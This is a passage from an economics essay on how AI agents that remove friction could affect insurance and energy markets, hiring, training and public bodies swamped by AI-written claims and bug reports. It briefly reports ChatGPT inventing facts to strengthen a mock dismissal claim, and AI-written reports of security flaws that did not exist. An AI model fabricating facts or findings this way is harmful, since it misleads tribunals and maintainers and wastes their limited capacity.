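The subsidy from customers who stay to those who switch used to be easier to see in British home and motor insurance. Insurers offered new customers a low price, sometimes below cost, and raised it a little at each renewal, a practice called price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that new customers paid £130 on average for combined buildings and contents cover, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £238. For motor insurance, the figures were £285 and £370. The FCA estimated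 that 6 million people were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion that year if they had paid the average for their risk.

Insurers competed hard for new customers, so they spent much of what loyal customers overpaid on discounts for new ones. If an insurer had equal numbers of customers paying £130 and £238, and moved them all to a single price that raised the same revenue, everyone would pay £184. People who switched every year would pay £54 more and loyal customers £54 less.

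Since January 2022, British insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing home or motor customer more than an equivalent new customer who bought in the same way. The FCA expected the rule to save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years, and later found that it had largely eliminated the extra charge for staying. Insurers closed the gap partly by raising prices for new customers. The effect on the average bill is harder to isolate, because the rising cost of repairs and replacement cars pushed motor premiums up steeply in 2022 and 2023.

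For the wider question about friction, the more interesting result is that insurers changed their prices and carried on, even though the rule took away a source of income the whole industry had relied on and took effect everywhere on the same day. They had notice, since the FCA had begun looking at the problem in 2018 and published the final rule in May 2021. Premiums also usually last only a year, so an insurer can reprice nearly all its business within twelve months, whereas a bank with twenty-five-year loans cannot.

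The ban also changes how AI agents would affect people who do not use them. Without it, an insurer can offer a low price to customers who use agents and recover the money from everyone else. Under the ban, an insurer that cuts its price to attract those customers has to offer equivalent renewing customers the same cut, so people who never compare prices benefit from the comparisons others make. The ban does not help them if their insurer decides not to compete and charges all its customers a high price.

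### Why British energy suppliers failed

British energy companies earned money from inertia in much the same way. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority found that about 70% of the six largest suppliers' household customers were on default tariffs, and that many could have saved over £300 a year by switching. Newer suppliers competed for the customers who did switch. By 2018 there were around 70 of these suppliers, many of them small and offering cheap fixed-price deals. A legal cap on default tariff prices took effect in 2019.

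Wholesale gas prices rose several-fold during 2021, and nearly 30 suppliers, which had served about 4 million households, failed within months. Most of those households were moved to other suppliers without losing their gas or electricity, but everyone paid for the rescue. The National Audit Office put the cost at £2.7 billion in 2022, or about £94 per household. That excludes Bulb, the largest supplier to fail, which the government kept running with public money.

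The suppliers went bankrupt with their customers still on the books. The cap was adjusted only twice a year, so default tariffs were soon lower than the cost of the energy they covered, and no supplier wanted to offer anything cheaper. Switching fell to very low levels, so these bankruptcies do not show what happens to an industry when customers find it too easy to leave.

To separate the causes, suppose a supplier with 100,000 customers can charge each of them £600 a year for wholesale energy, but the cost rises to £1,200 per customer.

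- If the supplier has already bought the year's energy at £600, it loses nothing.
- If it has bought nothing in advance, it loses £60 million. With £5 million of capital it fails, and with £70 million it survives.
- If it has bought nothing in advance and half the customers leave at once, it loses £30 million.

In the last case, the supplier would have benefited if customers had left. The failed companies had neither hedges, meaning energy bought ahead at a fixed price, nor enough capital to do without them. A review by the consultancy Oxera for the energy regulator, Ofgem, concluded that the rules had let suppliers enter the market and grow with very little of their own money at risk. Some had financed themselves with customers' advance payments. The owners kept the profits if prices stayed low, but other people paid most of the losses if prices rose.

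Easy switching did contribute earlier on. It allowed a thinly funded supplier with the lowest price to gain hundreds of thousands of customers within a couple of years. It also made hedging riskier. If a supplier buys a year's energy at £600 per customer and the market price then falls to £400, a rival can undercut it. The supplier then loses £200 on each customer who leaves, because it has to resell their energy at the lower price. Customers on fixed tariffs often had to pay an exit fee, which covered some of that loss, but those on default tariffs could leave for free. Ofgem later addressed this by requiring suppliers that gained customers to compensate the ones that lost them when wholesale prices fell sharply.

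Customers who did not switch therefore helped the older suppliers by making it safer to buy energy in advance. Exit fees and capital requirements could have provided the same stability, at a cost that people could see. If agents make switching universal, a supplier with little capital could attract most of the market in weeks instead of years, so a regulator would need to check its finances before it grew.

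### A scenario in which habit income disappears

The changes above happened in one market at a time, but CitriniResearch's fictional memo imagines them happening everywhere at once. In the memo, insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums they used to earn from passive renewals. Agents cancel forgotten subscriptions and compare twenty delivery apps before ordering dinner. They also pay merchants in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, to avoid card fees of 2–3%.

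Meanwhile, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies facing weaker sales replace more workers. Because the people losing their jobs were high earners, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Software companies start to default on loans that lenders had made on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. Some of the money for those loans came from life insurers, so the losses reach household savings. Investors then begin to doubt whether professionals who have lost their salaries can repay $13 trillion in mortgages. By the end of the story, unemployment is at 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak.

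Share prices fell the day after the memo was published in February 2026. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the Dow Jones index dropped 821 points, DoorDash lost 6.6% and IBM lost nearly 13%. Linas attributes the whole fall to the memo, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the memo may have partly caused it, which is the safer claim. Either way, the fall shows that investors were nervous but doesn't show that the scenario is likely.

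Economists and market commentators were mostly unimpressed. Daly's *The Convergence Problem* lists several responses besides the rebuttal from Citadel Securities: Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story", and Mike Konczal used standard macroeconomic models to examine its claims about who gets the income.

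Income that one side loses goes to someone else. If an agent cuts a family's insurance bill by $200, the insurer has $200 less and the family has $200 more to spend. In the memo, delivery drivers keep 90–95% of the fee once the big apps lose their dominance. The end of income from customers' habits therefore moves money, mostly from shareholders to customers, and is not by itself a reason for total spending to fall.

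The layoffs raise the same question. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. This would cause a depression only if the recipients left much of the money unspent and uninvested, and governments and central banks failed to make up the difference. CitriniResearch assumes something like this, with the gains going to a small group of owners while politicians argue and interest-rate cuts do little to help people who have lost their jobs. That is possible, but it is an assumption about distribution and policy that has little to do with friction.

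The argument about debt is harder to dismiss. Suppose a subscription company collects $100 million a year, $40 million of it from people who have forgotten they are members. It spends $50 million on running the service and $30 million on interest. If agents cancel the forgotten memberships and the company's costs stay the same, it has only $10 million left to pay the interest. The former members save $40 million a year, but that does not help the lenders. CitriniResearch's example is a $5 billion loan to the software firm Zendesk, made in 2022 based on the firm's recurring revenue. In CitriniResearch's story, the loan defaults in 2027.

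British insurers coped with losing their renewal income because they could reprice within a year, while the energy suppliers failed because they could not raise their prices when their costs rose. This suggests that the companies most exposed to AI agents are those with long-term debt backed by revenue from customers who can cancel quickly. Lenders could identify these companies by asking how much of a borrower's revenue comes from people who no longer use the product.

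## Applying for jobs, hiring and staying put at work

Employers also depend on inertia, because they train people and keep them on through quiet months expecting most to stay. When hiring, they depend on friction too, because the effort of applying discourages people with little interest in the job. AI agents could make it easier to apply for jobs, leave them and replace people who have left.

### What a cover letter used to show

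In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), the economist Michael Spence described employers who cannot see an applicant's ability but can see something, such as a degree, that takes able people less effort to get. If a degree is worth the effort only for able people, employers can sensibly pay graduates more, even if the degree taught them nothing.

A tailored cover letter used to work this way on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short digital jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs advertised there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter addressed the job, and the site's click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on the letter.

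Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants took about a minute and a half on average to read the advertisement and write the letter. Even so, those who took longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in their price.

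In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote the letter with one click. Its letters scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT, and the less time applicants spent on them, the higher they tended to score. By the spring of 2024, a better letter helped an applicant only as much as a $15 price cut, and it no longer predicted how well the job would go. The time an applicant had spent on the letter still predicted this, but employers could not see how long that was.

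Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the letters. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs of doing a job, which put them at a disadvantage when applicants competed on price alone. Their profiles did little to help, because reputation scores and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

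The real market has changed less than the simulated one. Letters kept more than half their value to employers, and after ChatGPT's release the hiring rate was only 3% lower and the completion rate 1% lower. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and found that employers gave less weight to letters and more to an applicant's past work there. Over six months, they found no evidence of a change in wages or in the share of jobs filled. This adjustment favours people with a record on the site over newcomers, for whom a good letter used to be one of the few ways to stand out.

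### More applications than anyone can read

The average job on Freelancer.com attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. Applications have risen in other job markets too. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were sending 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier. In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers counted 140 applications per graduate vacancy in 2023–24, up from 86 the year before. AI is not the only reason, since people also apply more widely when jobs are scarce.

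Suppose an employer has time to read 20 applications. If 40 people apply, the employer has an even chance of reading the best one. If software doubles everyone's applications, 80 people apply and the chance falls to one in four. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so applicants as a group gain nothing. But nobody can safely stop, because a person who goes back to sending half as many applications has about half the chance of finding work.

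Better writing can still be useful. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment in which software helped some jobseekers on an online platform with their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to get hired, and their employers were no less satisfied with them. Clearer writing seems to have helped employers recognize suitable people.

When Wiles and Horton offered employers AI-written drafts of job advertisements, the employers posted more jobs but were less likely to fill each one. The effort of writing an advertisement had apparently discouraged employers who were not serious about hiring. Without that effort, jobseekers spent more time applying for jobs that nobody would get.

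### Interviews conducted by software

Employers who can no longer rely on letters can ask applicants for a different kind of effort, such as a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI system that follows up on their answers. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied these interviews. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which sells the system. In one experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior engineering post, and about three-quarters of those invited to an AI interview did not complete it.

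The people who completed the interview seem to have been more serious about finding work. Five months later, 21% of those who completed it but failed had reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who didn't complete it. About a fifth of those who completed the interview had exaggerated their skills, listing a required skill in which the AI found no sign of competence.

Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing how recruiters had chosen them. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for finalists whom recruiters had picked with the help of AI interviews than for those picked from résumés alone. In a second experiment, where every candidate had completed the AI interview but only some recruiters saw the results, the gain was 17.5 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to above 30 points.

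This restores some of the information that letters used to provide, but it takes applicants much more time. If 2,500 people each spend 35 minutes on an interview for one vacancy, they spend almost 1,500 hours in total, and only one of them gets the job. The method also works only if applicants have to do the interview themselves. If an agent could answer convincingly for them, the interview would take them as little effort as a cover letter does now.

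The interview format affects who drops out. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Asking them to record answers with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 53%, while a live online interview cut it by 20%. An AI tool that scored the recordings was at least twice as good as human recruiters at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later, and its shortlists included more women. But the recordings put off many of the best-qualified applicants, so the tool never assessed them, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recordings.

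The largest trial is more favourable. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared human interviewers with AI voice agents. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that these comparisons are based on 53,660 applications, so they are much more precise than the micro1 results.

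In the same trial, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice preferred the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. It also reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews, so the AI did not remove the limit on how many applicants they could consider.

### Why workers accept less than they could earn

Finding a better job takes time, and moving to it is risky. This gives employers some power to set wages, because a firm that pays a little less than its rivals does not lose all its staff. If a worker adds p to a firm's income, a simple model puts the wage at

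w = p × ε/(1 + ε)

where ε is the percentage by which the firm's workforce would eventually grow if it raised pay by 1%. A worker who adds $60,000 a year earns $48,000 if ε is 4 and $54,000 if it is 9. Agents that made workers more responsive to pay would therefore move money from firms to workers, much as attentive savers force banks to pay more interest.

Many workers do not know what they could earn elsewhere. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer compared what German workers thought they would earn in other jobs with what similar workers earned. Workers whose pay would have risen or fallen by 10% if they moved expected a change of only about 1%. Those in low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere, so they would have the most to gain from an agent that just told them what other firms pay.

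But easy search does not guarantee competition. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small tasks, workers can compare employers and change tasks in minutes. Yet Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated ε there at around 0.1, far lower than in the example above. Something other than the difficulty of searching must have given those employers their power, so an agent that only searched might not help such workers much.

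### Training people who might leave

Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that in a perfectly competitive labour market, firms would not pay to teach skills that other firms could use. Rivals would offer a newly trained worker the full value of those skills, and the firm that paid for the training would have to match the offer or lose the worker. Yet German firms pay part of the cost of apprenticeships, which teach skills that other firms can use.

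Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in "Why Do Firms Train?" (1998). A worker's current employer knows better than other firms how good the worker is, so outside offers stay below the worker's full value. Training then raises output by more than it raises the wage, and the firm keeps the difference as long as the worker stays. Other obstacles to changing jobs can have the same effect.

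As an example, suppose training costs a firm $10,000 and raises a worker's output by $6,000 a year and their wage by $3,000. The firm gains $3,000 a year until the worker leaves. If a share q of workers quit each year and the interest rate r is 5%, the training is worth

3,000/(r + q)

to the firm, which has the same form as the value of a bank's deposits. With 10% of workers quitting each year, the training is worth $20,000, and the firm provides it. With 40% quitting, it is worth only $6,667, and the firm does not. The break-even point is a quit rate of 25%.

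The training can stop even if nobody quits. If agents help rival firms recognize trained workers, and the employer has to raise their pay by $5,000 to keep them, its gain falls to $1,000 a year. The training is then worth $6,667 to the firm, even with only 10% quitting. The training would still pay for itself in under two years wherever the worker went, so the economy loses if it stops. Workers could pay for the training themselves and keep the whole benefit, but many of those who need it most have no savings and cannot easily borrow.

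Acemoglu and Pischke showed that a labour market can settle into a pattern where few people quit and firms train a lot, or one where many people quit and firms train little. AI agents could push a country from the first pattern into the second, and it might not return by itself.

Non-compete agreements make it harder to leave a job by stopping workers from joining a rival firm. Evan Starr (2019) compared American states and found that average enforcement of these agreements, compared with none, was associated with 14% more training but 4% lower hourly wages. The comparison cannot prove cause and effect, but it suggests that when leaving is hard, firms train workers more and keep most of the benefit.

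### Keeping workers through a slump

Employers are often slow to dismiss people when business is bad. Suppose a worker costs $4,000 a month but a slump reduces the value of what they produce to $2,000. If dismissing them and later hiring and training a replacement would cost $15,000, the firm should keep them through any slump shorter than seven and a half months. Economists call this labour hoarding. Jon Fay and James Medoff surveyed American factories and found in 1985 that at the bottom of a downturn, the typical plant paid for about 8% more hours of manual work than production required. About half of those extra hours went into other useful work, such as maintenance.

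If agents cut the cost of replacing the worker from $15,000 to $5,000, the firm should dismiss them in any slump longer than two and a half months. Faster quitting would also discourage firms from keeping workers through a slump, since a firm gains little if those workers leave as soon as business recovers.

Firms may also keep workers' pay steady through an unwritten understanding that economists call an implicit contract. Suppose a worker produces $70,000 in good years and $50,000 in bad ones, and the firm pays $59,000 in both. If good and bad years are equally common, the firm makes an average of $1,000 a year. But if an AI agent finds the worker a job at $70,000 whenever times are good, the firm employs the worker only in bad years and loses $9,000 in each, so it would stop offering steady pay.

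Economists disagree about how common such contracts are. Paul Beaudry and John DiNardo found in 1991 that American workers' pay depended more on the lowest unemployment rate since they had taken the job than on the current rate. One would expect this if firms raised pay to keep people in good times and did not cut it in bad ones. Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii later argued that the pattern arises because people move into better-suited jobs when work is plentiful. If they are right, employers insure workers against pay cuts less than the 1991 result suggests, so AI agents could destroy less of that insurance.

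Reluctance to dismiss people can also make firms reluctant to hire. In the Great Recession, German output fell by more than American output, yet Germany lost few jobs. Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt (2011) found that German employers had hired unusually few people in the preceding boom. They estimated that this shortfall equaled about 40% of the job losses expected in the recession. Job losses were also low because flexible working-time agreements let firms cut hours. German workers who had jobs were therefore well protected, partly at the expense of people who had not been hired.

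### The missing white-collar jobs

Something similar may be happening in American offices. In a November 2026 study reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from pre-pandemic growth. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

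The shortfall is about 4.5% of the jobs that the earlier trend would have produced. Firms can shrink by this much without dismissing anyone. If 10% of a firm's staff leave in a year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5%. Existing staff may hardly notice, but people looking for a first job will find half as many openings.

AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to firms reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which describes AI as narrowing the first rung of office careers. Job postings offer some support for this. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

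*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides stronger evidence from payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so interest rates or a general hiring freeze are less likely to explain it. Firms mainly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay, which also fits the idea that they protect the people they already employ.

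None of this evidence concerns AI agents that search for jobs or screen applicants. It shows who is hurt when employers cut back under existing frictions. If dismissing and replacing workers were cheaper, firms might be more willing to risk hiring young people, but experienced workers would lose some of their protection.

### If everyone has an agent

If every worker had an agent looking for better jobs and every firm had one screening applicants, the main benefit would be better matches. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could make a method called deferred acceptance practical in ordinary labour markets. Workers rank jobs, and employers rank workers. Workers apply to their first choice, and employers provisionally hold the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody has another application to make. No worker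 and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got. People cannot rank thousands of jobs, but an agent that knew their preferences might be able to.

Screening agents remove the limit on reading time, but their rankings would still be only as good as the information behind them. If every applicant's agent writes an excellent application, a firm's agent can read them all and still be unable to identify the capable applicants, because the quality of an application no longer indicates ability.

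More frequent moves could also be wasteful. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year at one firm and could produce $61,000 at another, and replacing them would cost the first firm $8,000. The move is worthwhile for the economy only if the worker stays in the new job for at least eight years. An agent that considers only the worker's pay would recommend the move anyway, and might recommend another two years later.

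But the first firm can match the offer. If the rival offers $1,000 a year more, matching it will usually cost less than finding a replacement. Agents might therefore raise wages a lot without many more people leaving, and a jump in yearly quits from 10% to 40% is far from certain. Higher pay would still reduce what firms gain from training, so better outside offers are probably a bigger threat to training than shorter stays.

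Experienced workers would probably benefit from this, because employers can check their record and their skills are already worth bidding for. People starting out are in a weaker position because they depend more on signals of ability and on training that firms may no longer want to pay for.

### Limits and signals that have worked

Some job markets have dealt with too many applications by limiting them. John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman tested a soft cap in an online labour market. Each job stopped accepting applications after a certain number, unless the employer clicked a button to reopen it. Applications fell by 11%, with no detectable effect on the chance of a hire or on how well the job went. This suggests that many of the extra applications wasted time.

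Yinghua He and Thierry Magnac ran an experiment in a real admissions process for master's programmes and found that a low application cost reduced the number of applicants each programme had to screen without making the matches worse. The kind of cost matters if applicants have AI agents, because having to write another letter would no longer deter anyone.

Other markets let people apply widely but give them a few signals to show where they are most interested. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each new economist on the job market signal interest to two employers. Peter Coles and colleagues (2010) estimated that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about 7 percentage points. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tried something similar on a Korean dating site, where people could attach a virtual rose to a few of their proposals. A rose raised the chance of acceptance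 by about a fifth. It helped most when the recipient was less sought after than the sender and might otherwise have doubted that the proposal was serious.

Doctors applying for specialist training in the United States have used signals on a larger scale. In the 2020–21 season, applicants in ear, nose and throat surgery could signal five programmes. They received interviews from 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. This gap arose partly because applicants signalled programmes where they already had a good chance. A fairer comparison is with the programme each applicant would have signalled next, which offered interviews 23% of the time. Orthopaedic surgery later gave each applicant 30 signals, so many that programmes could take the lack of a signal as a lack of interest. The system therefore worked more like a cap on applications.

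A scarce signal keeps its meaning even when writing an application takes no effort, because using it on one employer means not using it on another. An agent could help applicants choose where a signal would do the most good. But the signal shows interest, not ability, so employers would still need tests, interviews or trial periods. The platform would also have to make sure each person has only one account, or an agent could open ten and get ten sets of signals.

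Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to charge fees instead. A $5 fee per application would discourage careless ones, but someone who has been out of work for six months and has to apply for 100 jobs would pay $500. If platforms gave each applicant a fixed number of signals, that person would pay no more than anyone else.

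## Public bodies that relied on human effort being limited

Most public offices don't limit how many people may write to them, because few people bother. Governments have rarely been able to watch or coerce a whole population, because that takes many people willing to do the work. AI weakens both constraints by reducing the human effort required.

### Offices sized for the people who write

Courts, complaints bodies and freedom-of-information offices plan their staffing largely around the number of people who wrote to them in earlier years. Journals and software security teams do much the same. That number leaves out everyone with a grievance, a question or a manuscript who decided writing it up was too much trouble. Budgets can also depend on past demand. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) points out that Britain's Department for Work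 and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

Few of these offices have much spare capacity, so a modest rise in demand can create a long queue. Suppose a tribunal decides 1,000 cases a month and receives 980. If AI makes claims easier to write and 20% more arrive, the tribunal receives 1,176 and its backlog grows by 176 a month. After two years, about 4,200 cases are waiting, more than four months' work. In British employment tribunals, claims rose by 39% in a year and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55%, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Judges warned that AI was increasing the number and complexity of submissions.

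Some organisations can stop taking submissions when too many arrive. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so for a while in February 2023, after submissions reached five times their usual number. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) contrasts the magazine with US federal courts, which cannot turn cases away wholesale and cannot get more judges unless Congress creates the posts.

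Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. In nearly all of them, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest by hand. The more serious cases, such as court claims and objections to tax valuations, involved services that had few limits on the number or length of submissions and had relied instead on the difficulty of applying. In one German case, letters to the social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The collection includes only surges already attributed to AI, so it cannot show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused.

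### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy found that for two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The increase came in civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, where the main task is to set out the facts clearly. The share barely rose in patent and securities cases. The new cases did not end any sooner than earlier ones, and by mid-2025, the number of filings and orders from the first 180 days of such cases had risen 158% above the average before AI.

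Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and giving up. A person goes alone if

(1 − a)d/π_S ≤ v ≤ [p − (1 − a)d]/(π_L − π_S)

where v is what the claim is worth if it succeeds, d is the cost of the effort of writing it, a is the share of that effort AI saves, p is the lawyer's fee, and π_L and π_S are the chances of winning with and without a lawyer. Say a lawyer charges $9,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and puts in effort worth $3,000. People then go alone with claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000. If AI saves nine-tenths of the effort, the range widens to between $1,000 and $29,000. Lawyers lose the claims above $20,000, and the court gains the ones below $10,000, which nobody used to bring.

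Most of the growth appears to be new cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that filings by people without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell only from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if people without lawyers had filed all the cases that lawyers no longer did, more than half of the increase would remain. Complaints that appeared to contain AI-written text were also more likely than others to come from first-time filers, so the growth is not mainly due to a few serial litigants using a new tool.

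Whether AI caused the increase is still disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, that household debts were growing, and that federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf cut back in 2025. It also questions the reliability of the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text in complaints. That last objection seems weak, since the software wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period but was flagging 18% by early 2026.

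The objection that economic hardship caused the increase is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 districts and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after allowing for the earlier trend. But prisoners do not face foreclosure or credit card bills as other people do, so the comparison does not rule out hardship as a cause. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, though nobody has shown how much.

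### A tribunal that can only ask for honesty

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which settles workplace disputes, received a little over 30,000 claims a year until about 2023. It received 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* reports that it had already received 44,039 by the end of April 2026, with two months of that year left.

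*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that a study by the Commission found 40–50% of applicants in dismissal-related cases were using AI. If the same share held for all claims, roughly 24,000 people a year would be using it, slightly more than the whole increase in claims since 2023. AI could therefore explain the whole increase only if hardly any of those people would have applied without it, which seems unlikely.

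The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, tried ChatGPT on an invented dismissal and had a claim ready in under ten minutes. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he called it a win for access to justice that a dismissed worker could find out so quickly about the Commission, its criteria and its 21-day deadline. But ChatGPT had also made up facts to strengthen the case and suggested how much compensation to expect.

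The Commission began overhauling its internal processes. Since 20 October 2026 it has also required anyone who uses AI to prepare documents to disclose this, check the content and make specific declarations (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). The rule may reduce invented facts, but it gives a worker with a true account and a weak case little reason not to apply.

### Too many good reports at curl

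Curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team, has perhaps thirty billion installations on phones, cars, televisions and servers. For years the project paid outsiders who found security flaws. During 2025 it received many more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed some of them in public. According to LWN, people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and anyone banned could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

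The junk reports largely disappeared, but the volume remained high. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports since March had been arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all with some help from AI, and that about 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that by late May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. On one day that month, the team received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier.

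If reports had risen more than fourfold and about the same share were confirmed, the number of real flaws reported must have risen about fourfold too. The effort of finding flaws had limited good reports as well as bad ones, and the maintainers had come to depend on that limit.

Stenberg's project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg described the relief and called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog the maintainers feared did not appear, and seven reports came in the first week after they reopened. But the relief did not last. Since 26 October, Stenberg has asked people to file reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help assess them, even though attackers can read them too.

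Closing intake can delay reports of serious flaws, and this harm is hard to see at the time. In September, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's new scanning tool reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had tried to report it in July, when intake was closed, a notice would have told them to come back in August.

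### Burdens that sort people by need

The quickest way for an office to deal with a flood of applications is to make applying harder again. Governments did this in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Whether it is a good idea depends on which applicants give up.

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in "Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients" (1982) that a burden, which economists call an ordeal, can direct help to the people who need it most. Suppose an office cannot check incomes and gives $100 to anyone who queues for five hours. Someone whose time is worth $8 an hour would give up $40 worth of time, so they would join. Someone whose time is worth $30 an hour would give up $150 worth, so they would stay at home. This sorting wastes $40 worth of time for each person who joins. If an AI agent could hold a place in the queue, nobody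 would waste that time, but the queue would no longer separate the two groups.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with a cash-transfer programme in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the government screened households automatically, using a test of what they owned. In the others, people had to go to a registration site and apply before taking the same test. Recipients in the villages that required an application consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, so the money was reaching poorer people. But moving the site an average of about 1.6 kilometres further away did not improve the targeting any more.

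Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), a study of US disability benefits, points the other way. It examined what happened when the Social Security Administration closed field offices where staff helped people apply. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If half of all applicants had qualified before, the closures removed 8 awards for every 10 applications. Most of the people who gave up would then have qualified, unless some of the lost awards belonged to people who still applied but filled in the forms badly without help. The losses were largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions.

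The two burdens worked differently. In Indonesia, the researchers concluded that better-off people mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the asset test, so even a short trip deterred them. In the United States, the burden was paperwork, which is hardest for people who are ill or read with difficulty. An AI agent that filled in disability forms well could undo some of the harm the closures did. In a programme like the Indonesian one, if applying took no effort, more people with little chance of passing would apply, and some would get the money because such tests make mistakes.

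Deshpande and Li also found that crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the extra distance. A flood of AI-written applications could have the same effect as closing an office, because people who cannot use AI and need to speak to staff would wait longer.

### What it cost to follow someone

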